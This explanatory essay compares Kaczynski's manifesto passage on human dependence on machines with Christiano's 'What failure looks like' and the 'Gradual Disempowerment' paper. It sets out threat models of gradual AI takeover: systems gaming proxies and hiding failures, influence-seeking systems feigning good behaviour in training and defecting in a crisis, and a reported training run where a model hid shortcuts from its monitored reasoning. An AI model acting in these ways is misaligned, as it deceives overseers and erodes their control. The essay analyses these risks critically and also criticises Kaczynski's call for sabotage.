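# Kaczynski's passage on dependence on machines, compared with modern arguments about gradual human disempowerment

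## What does Kaczynski's passage on dependence on machines say?

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign that ran from 1978 to 1995. In 1995 he used the threat of another bomb to get a newspaper to print the Unabomber manifesto, his 35,000-word essay against industrial civilisation. Paragraphs 171 to 174 deal with machines that outdo people at everything. He argues that humanity could drift into depending on such machines so heavily that it would have to accept their decisions, though nobody had ever chosen to give them power.

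The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy later quoted this passage on dependence in their writing about the future of technology. Researchers on AI risk have since made similar arguments, notably Paul Christiano in the post "What failure looks like" (2019) and Jan Kulveit and coauthors in the paper "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). Neither work cites Kaczynski, so any comparison has to rest on the texts, and similarities between them are not evidence that one writer learned from another.

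### The bombings and the manifesto

Kaczynski was an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley before he resigned and moved to a cabin in Montana, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) by the philosopher Ole Martin Moen. His first bomb exploded at a university in Chicago in 1978. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* lists sixteen attacks and three deaths: Hugh Scrutton, a computer store owner; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, a timber lobbyist. Most accounts put the number of injured at 23, but the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) puts it at 24.

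In June 1995 Kaczynski sent his essay, signed "FC", to The New York Times and The Washington Post. The Post printed it as a separate pullout on 19 September (FC, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, 1995). In an introductory note, the editors explained that the sender had threatened to mail a bomb "with intent to kill" unless one of the two papers published it, and that the Attorney General and the FBI director had recommended publication. The officials hoped that a reader would recognise the author. David Kaczynski did, and gave the FBI his brother's letters. Agents arrested Theodore Kaczynski on 3 April 1996. He pleaded guilty in January 1998 and died in prison on 10 June 2023 (DW, *'Unabomber' Ted Kaczynski dies in prison aged 81*, 2023).

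### The argument in five steps

Suppose, writes Kaczynski in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, that industrial society survives the next several decades and that people get the bugs out of it, so that it runs smoothly (paragraph 171). What kind of system will it be? He considers several possibilities, and the one that later writers quote goes like this:

1. Computer scientists build machines "that can do all things better than human beings can do them" (paragraph 172). Vast organised systems of machines then do all the work.
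2. People let the machines make more and more decisions, "simply because machine-made decisions will bring better results than man-made ones" (paragraph 173).
3. Society and its problems meanwhile grow more complex, until people are no longer capable of making intelligently the decisions that keep the system running.
4. At that stage the machines are "in effective control". People may still hold formal authority, but the machines determine what happens.
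5. People cannot just turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

Kaczynski describes a scenario in which people delegate one decision after another to machines, each time for sensible reasons, until they have "no practical choice" but to go along with the machines' decisions. He anticipates the objection that humanity would never be foolish enough to hand over all power, and replies that his scenario involves neither a voluntary handover nor a deliberate seizure of power by machines.

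In Kaczynski's passage, people are trapped because they can no longer judge the machines' decisions and can no longer stop the machines without serious harm. Either condition can occur without the other. Engineers understand a power grid well enough to run it, yet a city that shut its grid off for a month would be in serious trouble. A chess program finds moves that no human player would have found, but anyone can close it with no ill effect. Kaczynski describes people under both conditions, who can't overrule a particular decision because they don't understand it well enough, and can't shut everything down because they depend on the machines.

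Kaczynski assumes little about the machines beyond competence. He declines to guess how they would behave and says only that humanity's fate would be at their mercy, so his argument doesn't depend on their being hostile or having hidden goals. He also gives no reason to expect them to decide badly. This hardly matters to him, because he believes that people need what he calls the power process, which means having goals, working for them and attaining some of them. Most people, he says, also need some autonomy in this process (paragraph 33). In his view, people who live comfortably on decisions they cannot influence have already lost what is worth having. Readers who don't share that view will want to know whether the "better results" that persuaded people to delegate would continue once nobody could check them, a question that Christiano's post discusses.

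Kaczynski presents this as something that could happen. He writes that humanity "might easily" drift into this position and that the stage of excessive complexity "may be reached". In paragraph 177, however, he adds that the scenarios he has sketched are the kinds of outcome he thinks most likely.

### If people keep control, or the machines fall short

Paragraph 174 covers the case in which people keep control of the machines. The average man may then control his own car or personal computer, but a tiny elite will control the large systems. Kaczynski says this is already true today, but he expects two changes. Better techniques will give the elite more control over everyone else, and the masses will be "superfluous" because human work will no longer be necessary.

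What happens to most people depends on the elite's temperament. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after everybody, meeting their physical needs, giving each person a wholesome hobby and providing "treatment" for anyone dissatisfied. Kaczynski thinks life would then be so purposeless that the elite would have to engineer people to bear it. These people might be happy, but they would have been reduced to "the status of domestic animals".

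Rule by an elite may not stay separate from the drift into dependence on machines. The elite would be tempted to hand over its decisions like everyone else, because machines would make those decisions better too. Kaczynski gives no reason why the elite would resist this temptation when most people did not. Elite rule could therefore be an early stage of the same dependence, with the elite becoming dependent last.

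He also considers the possibility that computer scientists may fail to build such machines (paragraph 175). Human work then remains necessary, but machines take over the simpler tasks, so less able people can't find jobs and those with jobs must be ever more trained, reliable and docile. In a mixed case (paragraph 176), machines do most of the practically important work, and people keep busy shining each other's shoes and driving each other around in taxis. He calls this a contemptible way for the human race to end up.

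### The car

The dependence passage is short. About forty-five paragraphs earlier, Kaczynski had already made much of its argument with an example about motor transport (paragraph 127).

Kaczynski says a man on foot could once go where he pleased at his own pace, without obeying traffic rules or relying on a support system. At first, cars didn't reduce his freedom. Nobody had to own one, and anyone who bought one could travel faster and farther than before. Then cars became numerous, and governments had to regulate them. Drivers had to pass a test, get a licence, register and insure their cars, make monthly payments, and move with the flow of traffic. Most importantly, homes, jobs and shops spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of the places they needed to reach. They then had to have a car or use public transport, which Kaczynski thinks gives them even less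 control over their movements. Even people who still walk now have to wait at lights that exist mainly for the benefit of cars.

Kaczynski argues that a technology introduced as an option "does not necessarily REMAIN optional". Each buyer of a car makes a reasonable choice, but together these choices change everyone's options, including those of people who didn't buy one. Someone who refuses to own a car still has to live in a city shaped by other people's cars.

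Kaczynski generalises from the example of the car. He argues that each advance looks desirable on its own, and grants that it would have been absurd to resist the telephone (paragraph 128). Once people and institutions rely on an innovation, they can't do without it unless something more advanced replaces it; he asks his 1995 readers to imagine doing away with computers (paragraph 129). Nobody chooses the overall result, because societies develop through processes "not under rational human control" (paragraph 106). Most of the dependence passage follows from applying this argument to intelligent machines instead of the car.

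In a 2009 essay that The Roots of Progress quotes with approval in *Quote quiz answer*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly disputes the claim that technology has made people less free overall. He argues that new technology closes some options and opens many others, and that billions of people leave mountain shacks for cities to gain this freedom. His argument is a strong reply to that claim but a weaker one to the claim about dependence, since someone can gain options on balance and still be unable to return to the old arrangement. The car is also an imperfect model for intelligent machines, because people still write the traffic laws and understand roughly what those laws do. The example shows how an option becomes a necessity, but it doesn't show people losing the ability to judge.

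### From dependence to destruction

Kaczynski wanted to bring industrial society down. He argues that reform can't reconcile freedom with technology, because a small reform soon gives way to the long-term trend and a large one changes the whole of society in ways nobody can predict (paragraphs 100 to 113). He also argues that people can't keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad, since modern medicine, for instance, depends on chemistry, computing and a rich industrial economy (paragraph 121). He concludes that "the only way out" is to dispense with the system altogether (paragraph 140). He wants revolutionaries to aggravate its stresses until it breaks down, then destroy factories and burn technical books so that no one can rebuild it (paragraph 166). He concedes that a sudden breakdown would kill many people (paragraph 167).

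Shortly after the machine scenarios, Kaczynski says it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system" (paragraph 179). That conclusion doesn't follow from the dependence argument alone, though its placement suggests it does. Someone could accept all five steps and decide that people should keep certain decisions for themselves, maintain enough skill to check the machines, or not build machines of that kind. To justify destroying the system, Kaczynski has to add that no lesser measure could interrupt the drift and that collapse would be less bad than dependence.

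Kaczynski bases his claim about lesser measures on his principles of social change, which he calls "rules of thumb" (paragraph 110). His comparison with collapse depends on a value judgement that Moen finds hidden and one-sided. For example, Kaczynski admits that disease threatened pre-industrial people but says that they could accept the risk stoically. He makes no such allowance for the troubles of industrial life, because society imposes them. Moen points out that average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. A reader who counts that as a real gain has no reason to accept Kaczynski's remedy, even if they accept his account of the danger.

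The fifth step is also awkward for Kaczynski, because if switching off the machines would amount to suicide, that is a reason to leave them on. He answers that people should act before things get that far, since the bigger the system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be (paragraph 3). But that is a reason for any early action, and it supports an early limit on what people delegate at least as well as it supports sabotage.

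In a preface to a later collection, *Forward to Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski calls the need for collapse an "obvious consequence" of what he terms technological autonomy, the principle that people can decide what to do with a given device but can't control the overall development of technology or its long-term effects. He names the French thinker Jacques Ellul as the principle's chief exponent and says that the English writer Samuel Butler had foreshadowed it in the 1860s. Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, portrays a society ruled by "technique", meaning every method that people have worked out rationally for efficiency, in politics and human relations as much as in industry. As The Roots of Progress observes, people voiced a version of this worry long before computers existed, so it can't have rested on evidence about modern AI.

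Kaczynski adds that he knows of no conventionally published writer who has explicitly recognised collapse as the only way out, and he puts this down to timidity. A simpler explanation is that other writers haven't drawn this conclusion because it doesn't follow from his argument.

### Competition and the 2016 book

The dependence passage does not discuss competition. People in it delegate decisions to machines only because the results are better, so a society that noticed where this was leading could presumably accept somewhat worse decisions and keep control. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Kaczynski touches on why a society might not do this, though he never connects these remarks with intelligent machines. He writes that a small-business owner often has to adopt new technology to stay competitive (paragraph 120), and that people answer any proposal for the United States to slow down by objecting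 that the Japanese will get ahead (paragraph 195).

Two decades later, he added a theory of competition in the second chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2016). He had already set out most of it in an essay, *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011). The theory is about "self-propagating systems", which tend to promote their own survival and propagation, either by growing in size or power or by giving rise to new systems that share some of their traits. Examples include wolf packs, nations, corporations, churches and political parties. A system can be self-propagating without intending anything. Systems with the traits best suited to survival tend to last, which he admits is a tautology.

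Kaczynski argues that selection favours systems that pursue short-term advantage with little regard for the long term. He illustrates this with a forested region shared by several small kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more land grows more crops, supports more people and fields a stronger army. One that spares its trees out of prudence falls to its neighbours. Soon only reckless kingdoms remain, and when the forest is gone they all collapse. In a note to the 2011 essay, he gives a financial example. A savings bank that gambles on a property boom can pay higher interest, so it draws depositors away from its cautious rival and goes broke only when the bubble bursts.

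Applied to delegation, this argument fills a gap in the manifesto. A firm or state that kept decisions in human hands for safety would lose ground to one that did not, so recognising the danger would no longer be enough to avoid it. Kaczynski goes further. He says organisations look after the old and the disabled because they still need the majority, who would resent a system that threw people away. Once machines do the work more cheaply, organisations gain nothing by looking after anyone, and selection favours organisations that get rid of people, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. The machines would only need to outperform people at the technical decisions on which the dominant systems' short-term survival depends, whereas paragraph 172 of the manifesto supposes that they do everything better.

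The outcome is also different in the later theory. In the dependence passage, the system runs smoothly and people depend on it. In the book, a handful of global systems with modern technology and no ability to restrain themselves wreck the conditions they all depend on, probably leaving a planet where no complex life can survive.

Kaczynski says that in this chapter he is going "out on a limb" and can't prove his propositions, and his evidence is thin. The kingdoms are hypothetical, and he concedes that clean historical cases are hard to find. He offers the collapse of the Maya, granting that its causes are open to dispute but saying that competition of this kind was probably at least a contributing factor and may have been the most important one. He also argues that selection can't produce long-term prudence among global systems because there will be only dozens of them, or perhaps hundreds,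 while a species has millions of members. But such small numbers should also make selection less reliable at producing ruthlessness. He dismisses agreement among rivals by citing nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide, yet later in the chapter he mentions the phasing-out of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which rival states did agree to.

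## How does Christiano's "What failure looks like" compare with it?

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, offered it as an alternative to the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In Part I, people rely more and more on AI systems that are good at raising measurable scores, and higher scores gradually stop reflecting what people care about. In Part II, some of these systems turn out to be seeking power, and they stop cooperating in a crisis.

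Both parts of "What failure looks like" describe what happens if people fail at intent alignment, meaning that they can't build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Christiano says in the comments that in his median outcome people solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, whereas Kaczynski thought his own scenarios were the most likely outcomes. Christiano also writes that none of his concerns are novel, but he names no source for the idea of drift, and a forum reviewer called niplav wished he had linked to earlier work.

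### Proxies and their repair

Christiano begins with the example of a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work. This method can't be used to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what scores well, so it improves persuasion more than advice. Tobias Baumann objected in the comments that human organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure, and that a general AI should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano agreed that the weakness isn't a necessary feature of AI, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong.

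Since people can't easily measure what they care about, they will give AI systems proxies to pursue. A company's proxy for value to its customers is profit, and a system that searches widely enough for ways to increase profit will eventually manipulate customers and capture regulators. Police forces will reduce complaints and reported crime, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing people who complain. Legislatures will pass laws that seem to help constituents, until the easiest way to seem helpful is to weaken people's ability to perceive problems.

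Christiano expects people to cope with this for a while by noticing tricks, improving the measures and forbidding the worst abuses. But each repair requires somebody to understand what the systems are doing, and this gets harder as society grows more complex. Eventually people need AI to make the repairs. That AI has also learned by trial and error to pursue something measurable, so it has the same defect as the systems it is supposed to correct. By then a large reform would lower the scores that millions of other systems are working to raise, so those systems would act against it.

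Another commenter, Donald Hobson, thought that people would catch most of this early. An AI told to cut crime might make the crime report form longer, but people would quickly see why reported crime had fallen. He thought several public failures like this would slow the adoption of such systems. That is plausible for tricks that people can recognise, but Christiano's argument depends on the ones that remain after people have patched those.

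In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Sam Clarke gives an example without AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and the figures influence officers' pay and promotion. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke, who took the case from a podcast, thinks the pressure on police to improve their figures may have left cities less safe than they would have been without it. By the officers' estimate, though, crime still fell considerably, so the proxy exaggerated a real improvement, whereas in the later stages of Part I proxies would hide a decline.

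### A training run at Google

The interviews exposed the gap in New York because officers could explain what they had done. Researchers can do something roughly equivalent with AI by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts dropped by 61%.

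Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visibility of the model's thoughts, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

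One step of Christiano's argument therefore occurs in real systems. Pressure on a visible sign of a problem can remove the sign and leave the problem, without anyone intending it. But this was a small run that wasn't used in any production model, and we can't tell from it how common such failures are. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

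We can infer even less from the run about a whole society. Google's researchers found the discrepancy because they could also examine the solutions. A society has many such checks, including courts, journalists and people's own experience. Christiano predicts that optimisation would eventually undermine those checks faster than people could find new ones, and a single training run can't test that.

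### Better results, or results that look better

Christiano and Kaczynski both describe a loss of control with no clear moment of handover. In Kaczynski's passage, people miss the loss because each act of delegation is an improvement. Christiano also expects real improvements, and writes that people "really will be getting richer for a while". In his account, people also miss the loss because they judge their situation largely by the proxies that the machines are raising.

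Complexity also plays a different role in each argument. Kaczynski expects decisions to become too complex for people to make. For Christiano, the critical task is checking and correcting the systems that make the decisions, and people could lose the ability to do this while still understanding many individual decisions.

Kaczynski and Christiano disagree mainly about the results of machine decisions. Kaczynski grants that the machines decide better, but objects that people have lost control. In Christiano's account, the results get worse while continuing to look good. If engineers solved intent alignment completely, so that every machine tried to do what its operators wanted, the failure Christiano describes in Part I would not begin. Kaczynski's complaint would still apply, because people would still depend on decisions they had no part in making. A reader who puts little value on autonomy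 can therefore dismiss Kaczynski's worry and still have good reason to share Christiano's.

Christiano's examples of extortion and false security don't settle how bad his outcome would be. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than ours, and thinks Christiano had in mind something in between, where life is better than today but human values are only one force among many and people get to use perhaps 1% of the universe's resources. If so, much of what people lose in Part I is their say over the future, which brings Christiano closer to Kaczynski. But Christiano seems to value that say because it affects how the future turns out, while Kaczynski thinks people need to direct it themselves.

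### Part II and the sudden breakdown

Only Part I of the post describes a slow, non-violent alternative to the robot uprising, though the whole post is often summarised that way. When the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote about it for Vox, Carl Shulman complained in the comments on the post that Christiano's phrasing had misled readers into thinking that no robot armies were involved. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to Part II, which he said was "more like Terminator". He also conceded that Part I might be short. AI progress would be fast by then, so the period between people losing control and the start of violence might last about a year.

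In Part II, Christiano describes training as a search through a huge number of possible behaviours that keeps the ones that score well. His example is a system whose real goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. If it understands its situation, it will do well in training, because only systems that do well get to influence anything later. Its score will look the same as that of a system whose goal is simply to do the job. Christiano calls this behaviour influence-seeking, and he doesn't know how often training would produce it. One reason to expect a lot of it is that many different goals lead to it. But training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goal before they were clever enough to fake one.

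These systems would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to the systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way for a system to gain power. Whoever screens the systems has to understand more than the systems do. Once people no longer understand enough, the screening must itself be automated, and the automated screeners carry the same risk.

The influence-seekers are useful and harmless for a long time, because that is how they gain influence. Their incentives change once society is too automated to recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. He expects such a failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock puts some systems in conditions that their training didn't cover, and their errors disrupt other systems. The influence-seekers then have more to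 gain from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate. People could not simply rebuild, as they do after an ordinary disaster, because they would be sharing the world with powerful systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

Richard Ngo, who also works on AI risk, doubted this step. He argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose, so they should police one another, much as the world's leaders don't all launch coups at once. Wei Dai replied that something like this did happen in China's warlord era, when many military commanders broke away without strong coordination. Ngo reread the post in 2020 and became more sceptical, because Christiano never specifies what the failing systems do or what distinguishes recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. This criticism is fair, because all of Part II depends on the threshold between the two, and Christiano gives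 no way of telling how near it is.

Kaczynski sets aside the possibility that machines seize power, so most of Part II has no counterpart in the dependence passage. It has more in common with his 2016 argument that competition favours whatever is best at spreading itself, and Christiano's examples of influence-seekers include organisms and companies obsessed with growth. But Christiano also allows for "bloodless revolutions". As armies and bureaucracies become automated, leaders may one day discover that they hold only nominal authority. A general gives an order and nothing happens, and the attempt to respond fails in the same way. Kaczynski also distinguishes formal authority from effective control, but his machines could be in control while carrying out every order, whereas Christiano's have stopped obeying.

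### The price of stopping

Christiano comes closest to Kaczynski's point about the off switch in a remark about preparing for such a breakdown. He can't see how unaided humans could withstand it without a large effort to reduce their dependence on "potentially brittle machines", which he says might be very expensive. Kaczynski makes a stronger claim, that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. He describes people who can't give up machines that still work, whereas Christiano is concerned that the machines may fail while people still depend on them.

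Stopping is also hard in Part I, where Christiano expects that some states may "really put on the brakes" and then fall behind economically and militarily. Clarke lists five things that could make the situation permanent: competition, lobbying by those who profit, honest disagreement about whether anything is wrong, dependency, and resistance from the AI systems. Clarke describes dependency as a loss of skills as well as alternatives. If AI did the work of doctors and lawyers, a society would probably close most of its medical and law schools, and after that nobody could take the work back.

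Of Clarke's historical cases, the spread of farming is the closest to the dependence passage. Communities that farmed grew larger and displaced those that foraged, although farming arguably made the average person's life worse for thousands of years. After some generations the farmers could not return to foraging, because there were too many of them and they had lost the skills. The colonisation of New Zealand is closer to Christiano's account. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, and trade made Māori better off at first, but the British had their own aims and later turned to confiscation and war.

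The commenters' best objection to Part I also applies to Kaczynski. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the argument seems to assume human reasoning will stay at its present level while machines improve, although people could use the machines to reason better. Shulman similarly thought that fairly well-aligned AI would help people fix the remaining problems, and that if people had already lost the power to fix things, they would soon lose nearly everything. Another commenter, SoerenMind, answered that this help is useful only if people can check it. But people can often check answers they couldn't have found themselves, and neither Kaczynski nor Christiano shows that this will stop being true of the most important decisions.

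Christiano thinks the loss would become permanent mainly through misaligned power-seeking, meaning AI systems that pursue power for goals people didn't intend, rather than through dependence. He says this in a later remark about Part I, which a commenter called Mau quotes under the post. In Kaczynski's account, dependence is enough to make the loss permanent, because giving up the machines would do people too much harm.

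## How does "Gradual Disempowerment" compare with it, and does the shared argument hold?

Christiano's slow failure begins with AI systems that don't do quite what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control even if each system followed its instructions. They trace this risk to economies, cultures and states, institutions that have served people tolerably well because they couldn't run without people. AI may remove that constraint.

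### The argument in six claims

1. Societies run on large systems such as economies and governments, which broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
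4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. They say it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

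In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. The two figures overlap, since the first measures what people spend and the second what they earn. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce it. Farmers, shippers and baristas will supply coffee to a stranger who can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they can do useful work. If AI did the work, people would have to get that money some other way.

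Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. Once AI systems also create and pass on ideas, an idea could do people great harm and still spread.

### The rentier state

For governments, the rentier state is a partial precedent. It lives largely on income such as oil revenue and relies much less on taxing its citizens. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put other governments in a similar position. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, they will also generate most of its tax revenue, and the government will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

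An oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. A government with automated forces would not need them, so it could ignore its citizens more completely than any oil state has. But oil money doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It also still taxes its citizens heavily, so we can't learn from it what happens when a government no longer needs taxpayers.

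Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can corrupt each other as easily as they can correct each other. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth for decades to shape both public policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone with taxes on AI companies. People would have incomes again, but they would have lost their leverage as taxpayers, and the government would have gained leverage over them.

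### Rich and powerless, or simply poor

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards zero. Crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

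Relative disempowerment resembles the smoothly running society in Kaczynski's dependence passage. Kaczynski gives the well-kept people in that society the status of domestic animals, and "Gradual Disempowerment" compares people in its extreme economic case to cattle on an industrial farm, which don't understand or influence the systems that feed them. Kulveit and colleagues object to relative disempowerment because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chooses. A reader can share that objection without accepting Kaczynski's theory that each person needs to struggle for goals and attain them.

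### Who depends on whom

The dependence passage describes people coming to depend on machines, while *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that stop depending on people. These changes would probably happen together, though one could happen without the other. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss some ways people might come to depend on machines. They expect people to stop learning skills that AI will soon replace, and they suggest that parts of culture may become impossible to take part in without AI, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

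A farming community that grows its own food and uses no AI would be safe from the trap in Kaczynski's fifth step, since its members could still eat if they lost every computer in the world. "Gradual Disempowerment" implies that they would still be in danger, because a data-centre company might outbid them for their land under laws passed by a government that doesn't need their taxes, labour or goodwill.

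So the two arguments give different reasons why people could not switch the machines off. Kaczynski's reason is that people would not survive it. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that the people who wanted to do it could not make it happen, because companies and governments would own the machines and benefit from them, and a strike or boycott would no longer do the owners much harm. This could be true even if everyone were able to live without the machines. GideonF (2025) considers this possibility in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, a project that four of the *Gradual Disempowerment* authors mentored.

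Kaczynski came closer to the institutional argument in paragraph 174, where he wrote that the masses would become "superfluous", and in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, where he argued that organisations look after the weak only while they need the majority. The book described what "Gradual Disempowerment" calls implicit alignment, nine years before the paper. His theory of competition also has a counterpart in the paper, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that don't.

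None of this shows that "Gradual Disempowerment" drew on Kaczynski. Its survey of related work begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks, which includes the slow erosion of humanity's potential or its core values. The paper cites Christiano, but not Kaczynski or Joy.

### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response:

- **Measurement.** Researchers would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.
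- **Limits on AI influence.** Governments would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people.
- **Stronger human influence.** Societies would develop faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.
- **System-wide alignment.** Researchers would study how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests.

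"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the limits are unlikely to hold for long. The more a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind its rivals. The paper lacks even a convincing picture of what success would look like for the fourth response. It says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

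Kaczynski also thought that long-term trends undo small reforms, and he concluded that people had to destroy the system. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people can still intervene, and that doing so will take research, regulation and international coordination. Their diagnosis leaves more room for reform. People can only fix dependence on machines by relying on them less, but if the trouble is that institutions no longer need people, then people might keep the machines and secure their influence through laws, votes or property that don't depend on being useful. Much of the debate about the paper concerns whether such guarantees would last.

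### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. He calls them technologically deterministic because technology advances in them largely under its own momentum, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it.

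Jedlička points to the Luddites, who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when rioters broke threshing machines. He expects AI to divide people similarly. Those who earn their living from the AI industry would defend it, and those who lost jobs or autonomy might organise against it. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds. The expectation of very powerful AI could alone provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, and he calls this a social singularity.

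The complaint about feedback is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, redistribution and cultural resistance, and argue that each may fail or shift the burden elsewhere. But they don't show that such efforts would usually fail. They also say little about organised opposition, beyond suggesting that a government with advanced AI could predict and suppress unrest.

Jedlička's historical cases also have a weakness. He grants that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. Workers who later won concessions from industry did so largely because employers needed them, so their success is a poor guide to what people could achieve once nobody needs their labour. The cases do suggest that people would fight earlier, while they still had leverage. But Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly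 broke out. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, by then unrest might no longer work.

The charge of determinism is more damaging to Kaczynski, because he holds that societies develop through processes outside rational human control, yet he calls for a revolution. A movement strong enough to bring down industrial society would presumably be strong enough to regulate part of it. Kaczynski could reply that a system is easier to destroy than to control, but a movement for regulation would attract far more supporters.

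### Who would own the machines?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that AI may do all the work but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials. He sees little reason for that group to lose control as well, unless AI is misaligned. With truthful AI advisers, its members would see the danger coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

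This objection is weaker against Kaczynski, because paragraph 174 already describes rule by a tiny elite. Most people would lose their influence in either case.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that property protects people only as long as the state enforces it. Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does today. A reply on Kulveit's behalf explained that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. It also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since gone public, so people with money to invest can now buy its shares.

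The author also questioned whether an elite with formal power would keep real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, as they did in the thirteenth century, but the king now has little say in what they collect or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up power knowing what had happened to other kings. The example is good evidence that formal and effective control can separate, but not that they do so peacefully.

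In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics pass the problem from one institution to another. People who worry about the economy expect the state to redistribute income, and people who worry about the state expect culture or democracy to restrain it. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but all of these institutions would depend less on people at the same time. A commenter asked why modern economies already support so many people who contribute nothing to them, and another answered that workers care about their relatives. This exposes a gap in the argument that institutions serve people because they need them, since affection and moral conviction also influence institutions. But the people who now insist on care for children and pensioners are mostly people whose work and taxes institutions still depend on.

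Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might get them more of what they want. This objection is strongest against Kaczynski, who grants that the machines decide better and so can only defend autonomy for its own sake. But autonomy also protects people when others turn against them. Germany bought cheap Russian gas for decades and could see the savings every year, but the danger of relying on it became obvious in 2022, when Russia cut supplies. People who lived comfortably in an economy run by AI could be similarly exposed, and they could not tell from years of good results how they would fare if whoever controlled the machines stopped caring about them.

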